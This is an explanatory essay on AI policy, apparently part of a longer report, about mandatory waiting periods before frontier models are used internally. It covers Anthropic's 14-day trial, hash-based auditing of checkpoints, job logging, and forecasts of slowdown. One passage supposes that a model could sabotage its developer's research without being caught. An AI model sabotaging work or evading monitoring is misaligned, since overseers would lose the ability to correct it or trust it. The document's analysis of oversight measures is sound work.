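Most of the testing windows listed earlier are shorter than the norm calls for. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, also had only one week each with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some of these models were updates of earlier ones, so a short window does not prove that anyone ignored the norm. This is a weakness of the norm, because outsiders can't easily tell when a developer has broken it.

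### Waiting before a company uses its own model

A minimum wait before public release does not cover the time when only the developer's staff use the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that internal use could pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, and that even storing a powerful model could be too dangerous if somebody might steal it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and opposes delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, the company can keep using a model that nobody outside has seen to build its next one.

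The concern is greatest when a model helps build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

At the end of that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law that would include a speed limit on this process. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the details. If a new frontier model had "significantly greater capabilities", its developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is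 "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day minimum wait as an experiment. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait is much longer than the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, but it blocks only research into making future models more capable, not all use in the company's coding tools.

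Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time. The Straits Times saw the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. That is plausible, and it fits the earlier argument for a common rule. It also means the trial can't show how companies would behave under a longer wait that applied to all of them.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The backlog appears to have been large, though the count does not measure how serious the issues were.

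Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company has also paused general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough. It limited internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. By Amodei's account, a leading company postponed both training and sales to finish safety work. The pretraining delay is better evidence of this than the pauses of August 2026, which followed incidents or alarming test results.

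### How an auditor could time the wait

A waiting period works only if somebody knows when it began and which model it covers. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes using a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a model's exact weights (the numbers that training produces). Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from it. The developer can therefore register a model with an auditor without handing it over.

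In Wang's plan, a legislature would set the wait at ten days and could later raise it to as many as 90. Throughout training, the developer would select checkpoints for testing and file the hash of each one with the auditor. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety tests until its wait was over. They could continue to train it, but the resulting checkpoint would have a new hash and its own wait.

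| Day | What happens | Newest version staff may use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer files the hash of checkpoint A | The previous model |
| 4 | Testers find a weakness in A | The previous model |
| 6 | The developer files the hash of B, a repaired version of A | The previous model |
| 10 | A's wait ends | A, with its known weakness |
| 16 | B's wait ends | B |

On day 10, the company has to choose between using the flawed version and waiting six more days for the repaired one. With a 90-day wait, every repair would take three months to reach the staff, and a company might decide that small repairs were not worth making. Wang mentions that the clock could instead start from an earlier checkpoint that is similar enough to the final one. This would shorten the wait for B, but somebody would have to judge the similarity. The hash can't show how similar two checkpoints are, because even a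 tiny change alters it completely.

The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a certain capability level would be exempt. A developer that wrongly treated a model as exempt would face a penalty, which Wang has not specified. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint for one purpose, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and a newly trained one could counter it. The body that sets the standards would then confirm or cancel the exception.

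Wang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint during the wait as well, but rejected the idea because it would give developers an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep inventing better methods in the meantime, so the next training run might produce a larger jump in ability.

A registered hash would at least let an auditor tell whether the tested model and the released one were identical. Without one, readers of OpenAI's tests had to trust the company that the tested checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that no outsider can currently confirm that a company tested the same system that people are using.

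### How much the waits would slow AI

Forecasters have used computer models of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. Lifland reports median delays to AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work, and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

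| Measure | Source | AI research automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Lifland | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | Not given |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Not given | Not given | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Not given | Not given | 126 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Lifland | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | Not given |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure the delay to different events. More new models have to wait before a later milestone is reached, so its total delay is longer. The two sets of figures are broadly consistent but not independent, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The medians also come from wide ranges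 of possible outcomes.

A wait slows research only partly because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers continue to use the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind. A rough formula gives the delay from one wait:

delay = length of wait × (1 − research speed with old model / research speed with new model)

Suppose the old model makes research 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. A 60-day wait then delays progress by 12 days. If a later model makes research 5 times as fast and its successor makes it 10 times as fast, the same wait delays progress by 30 days. By this formula, no single wait can delay progress by more than its own length, so a delay of 126 days would require 60-day waits for at least three models in turn.

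Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay has a much smaller effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The delay happens once, and other research continues in the meantime.

Many people who welcome waiting periods think the currently proposed ones are too short. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Wang quotes an earlier idea from the AI Futures Project to allow only models trained at least nine months ago to do AI research.

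These forecasts measure how much a wait slows AI progress, but even a wait that hardly slows progress gives testers more time with each model. If a danger took testers 60 days on average to find, as in the earlier example based on GPT-4, they would have a 21% chance of finding it in 14 days, 63% in 60 days and 78% in 90. Two weeks is short by that measure too, although it is probably enough for dangers that testers already know how to look for.

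### What companies do with the time

A waiting period does not force anyone to test. The insurer at the start of this section tests for 23 of its 28 days because it pays for some of the harm. If it paid for none, it could leave the agent untouched for 28 days and launch it with all 40 faults. Amodei therefore also wants the law to make companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test the model, and embedded evaluators could check whether the company's safety practices worked as it described them.

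A legal minimum can also become the usual testing time. A company that used to test for six weeks may stop after four once the law requires only four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect companies from liability for harm. Liability would give companies a reason to keep testing past the minimum if they still expected to find serious faults. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei but thinks liability alone can't ensure safety.

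The last day of the wait can become a deadline, with the same risk of hurried decisions as at the FDA. The rule could reduce this risk by extending the wait whenever testers report something serious in its final days.

Software engineers have a related objection to freezes, in which a company stops releasing changes after a failure. QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026) summarises a talk by two Netflix employees, who call the safety of a blanket freeze an illusion. Security patches have to wait during the freeze, and when it ends, a backlog of changes goes out all at once. Wang's plan would partly avoid this because each checkpoint has its own end date. The emergency exception would help with a few urgent repairs, but not routine ones.

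Instead of fixing a period, a law could let a company use a model only once its safeguards were good enough. Amodei favours a similar approach to slowing AI development more widely. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power because pauses give companies an incentive to build safer technology. Unlike a fixed period, a condition rewards useful safety work. But officials would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and Lifland thinks disputes over such decisions are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Checking that 60 days have passed is much easier. A law could require both, with the fixed period as protection against a hurried judgment.

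### Which models and which work count

Companies would have an incentive to argue that a model was not new enough to require a wait. Anthropic decides for itself which models advance the frontier. A company could also avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones, unless the rule compares each model with the last one that completed its wait, as Wang's does.

It is harder to stop companies from relabelling the work. Under Anthropic's trial, a new model may still do other jobs during the 14 days, and a program it writes for safety tests could also make training more efficient. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe such misclassified research as one of the attacks they worry about most. They propose that companies log every job on their computers, including who ran it, when, and with which model or data. An outside auditor would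 verify the totals, and each company would publish descriptions of, for example, 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as not improving capabilities.

Dean and Larsen estimate that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies had a strong incentive to cheat. They also suggest using the logs to verify waiting periods. An auditor with the logs and the registered hashes could look for jobs in which a model ran too early. The logs would be less useful for determining a job's real purpose.

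Some critics want the public to have the model during the wait. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model should help build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. Patel expects companies to release less and less of what they use internally, because each release takes work that slows their research. Under the proposed rule, users would meet a model's problems before the model helped build the next one. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes a similar rule without the 90-day minimum, but accepts that it would not slow development enough on its own.

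One objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Patel replies that such a model is even less suitable for building its successor, because a company that can't catch users misusing a model probably can't catch the model sabotaging the company's research either. Patel would still give companies time to build safeguards before release.

But this amendment could increase the pressure to release early. Another week of testing before a launch now costs a company a week of sales. If its research also depended on the launch date, that week would delay its next model too. In the release-time model described earlier, this raises the cost of delay and leaves more faults at launch. Patel's rule would therefore work better with a separate minimum for testing before the launch, so that a company could not start the 90 days sooner by skipping tests.

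### Rivals abroad and the antitrust problem

A US waiting period would not bind developers in China. If they carried on unaffected, Gould and Bostock's estimate implies that a 60-day wait could cut the American companies' lead by about four months by the time anyone reached superintelligence. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

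Lifland thinks US companies' lead over China is far too short for the years of slowdown that safety requires. The response recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, US companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

Each side would need to check that the other was keeping such an agreement. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical tools for this are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. A waiting period would be harder to verify than a shutdown, because the data centres would stay open and inspectors would need to know what each model was doing.

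Even among American companies, a voluntary slowdown depends on trust. Scientific American reports that Anthropic had earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, which it said would require the leading developers to take part and credibly show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine, and said Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, which is some evidence against that view.

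A joint slowdown could also be illegal, because US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

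The objection applies mainly to waits that companies agree on together. Anthropic adopted its 14-day trial alone, and a law could impose the same wait on every developer without any agreement. But passing a law takes time. Companies could start a joint wait sooner, though they may hesitate while the courts consider whether even speaking in favour of one counts as an agreement.
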